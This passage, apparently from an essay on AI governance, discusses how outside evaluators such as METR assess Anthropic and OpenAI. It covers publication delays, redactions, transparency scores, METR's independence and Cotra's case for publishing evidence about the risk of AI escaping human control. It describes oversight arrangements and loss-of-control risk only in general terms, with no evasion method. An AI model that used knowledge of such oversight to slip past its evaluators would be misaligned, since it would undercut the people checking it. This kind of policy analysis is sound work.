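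A request to delay publication can be harmless if OpenAI needs two weeks to repair a security flaw, but a delay of several months could make a finding useless because the company replaces its models so quickly. It would help if assessors always published the dates when they finished their work and when the company let them release it, so that anyone could see how long the company had known about the findings.

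### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help people misuse a model, and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions with the public. The company announced in October that a six-person METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

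It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, which built Rotterdam's welfare model. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

The argument for secrecy is strong when a detail would help an attacker. Anthropic's other explanation, that publication would accelerate other developers, is also partly persuasive, because publishing a study about the dangers of fast AI research could speed that research up. But the explanation is convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary. A second reader with no commercial interest, such as a government official, could review the redactions without making the details public.

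Developers also disclose little about their models publicly. They scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and OpenAI scored zero on disclosing how it acquired its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces the company's answer for two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI listed public information, material from partners, and information from its users and human trainers. An auditor could not tell from this list how OpenAI had gathered any of the data, or whose data were missing.

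The index counts only public information, so OpenAI could give METR a complete account of its training data in confidence and still score zero on the same question. Embedded evaluators therefore may not make the companies more transparent to everyone else, and could even give them a reason to publish less.

### Independence and authority

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team such as METR ongoing access. He compared embedding evaluators in AI companies to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

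Gyges relies partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if the same standard applied.

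METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it meets one standard that New York's bias auditors do not. Anthropic wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR's best work requires access to Anthropic's data, so METR depends on the company to some extent. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the exercise.

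Some evidence suggests that these ties haven't kept METR quiet. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, disputed the August one and announced that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Outsiders can't know what METR would have written without a relationship to protect, but an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have published these statements.

METR has not always wanted the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implies a much stronger role than the one METR described.

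Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk that a powerful AI system might escape human control. Auditors need a standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague to verify. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with nothing to gain from faster development could join the debate.

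Cotra's approach also partly answers the objection about independence. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other researchers can judge their work, and a company would gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator. She accepts that redactions and limited time make complete openness impossible. She believes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report, which she helped write, could interpret the incident about as well as she could. That was not true of METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later, because the company had removed most of the best evidence.

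Publishing evidence does not give an evaluator any authority, however. OpenAI and Anthropic can end their arrangements with evaluators and do not have to follow their advice, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In the US, Congress could at least obtain the missing evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all, but thinks Congress should ask to see the full version. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.
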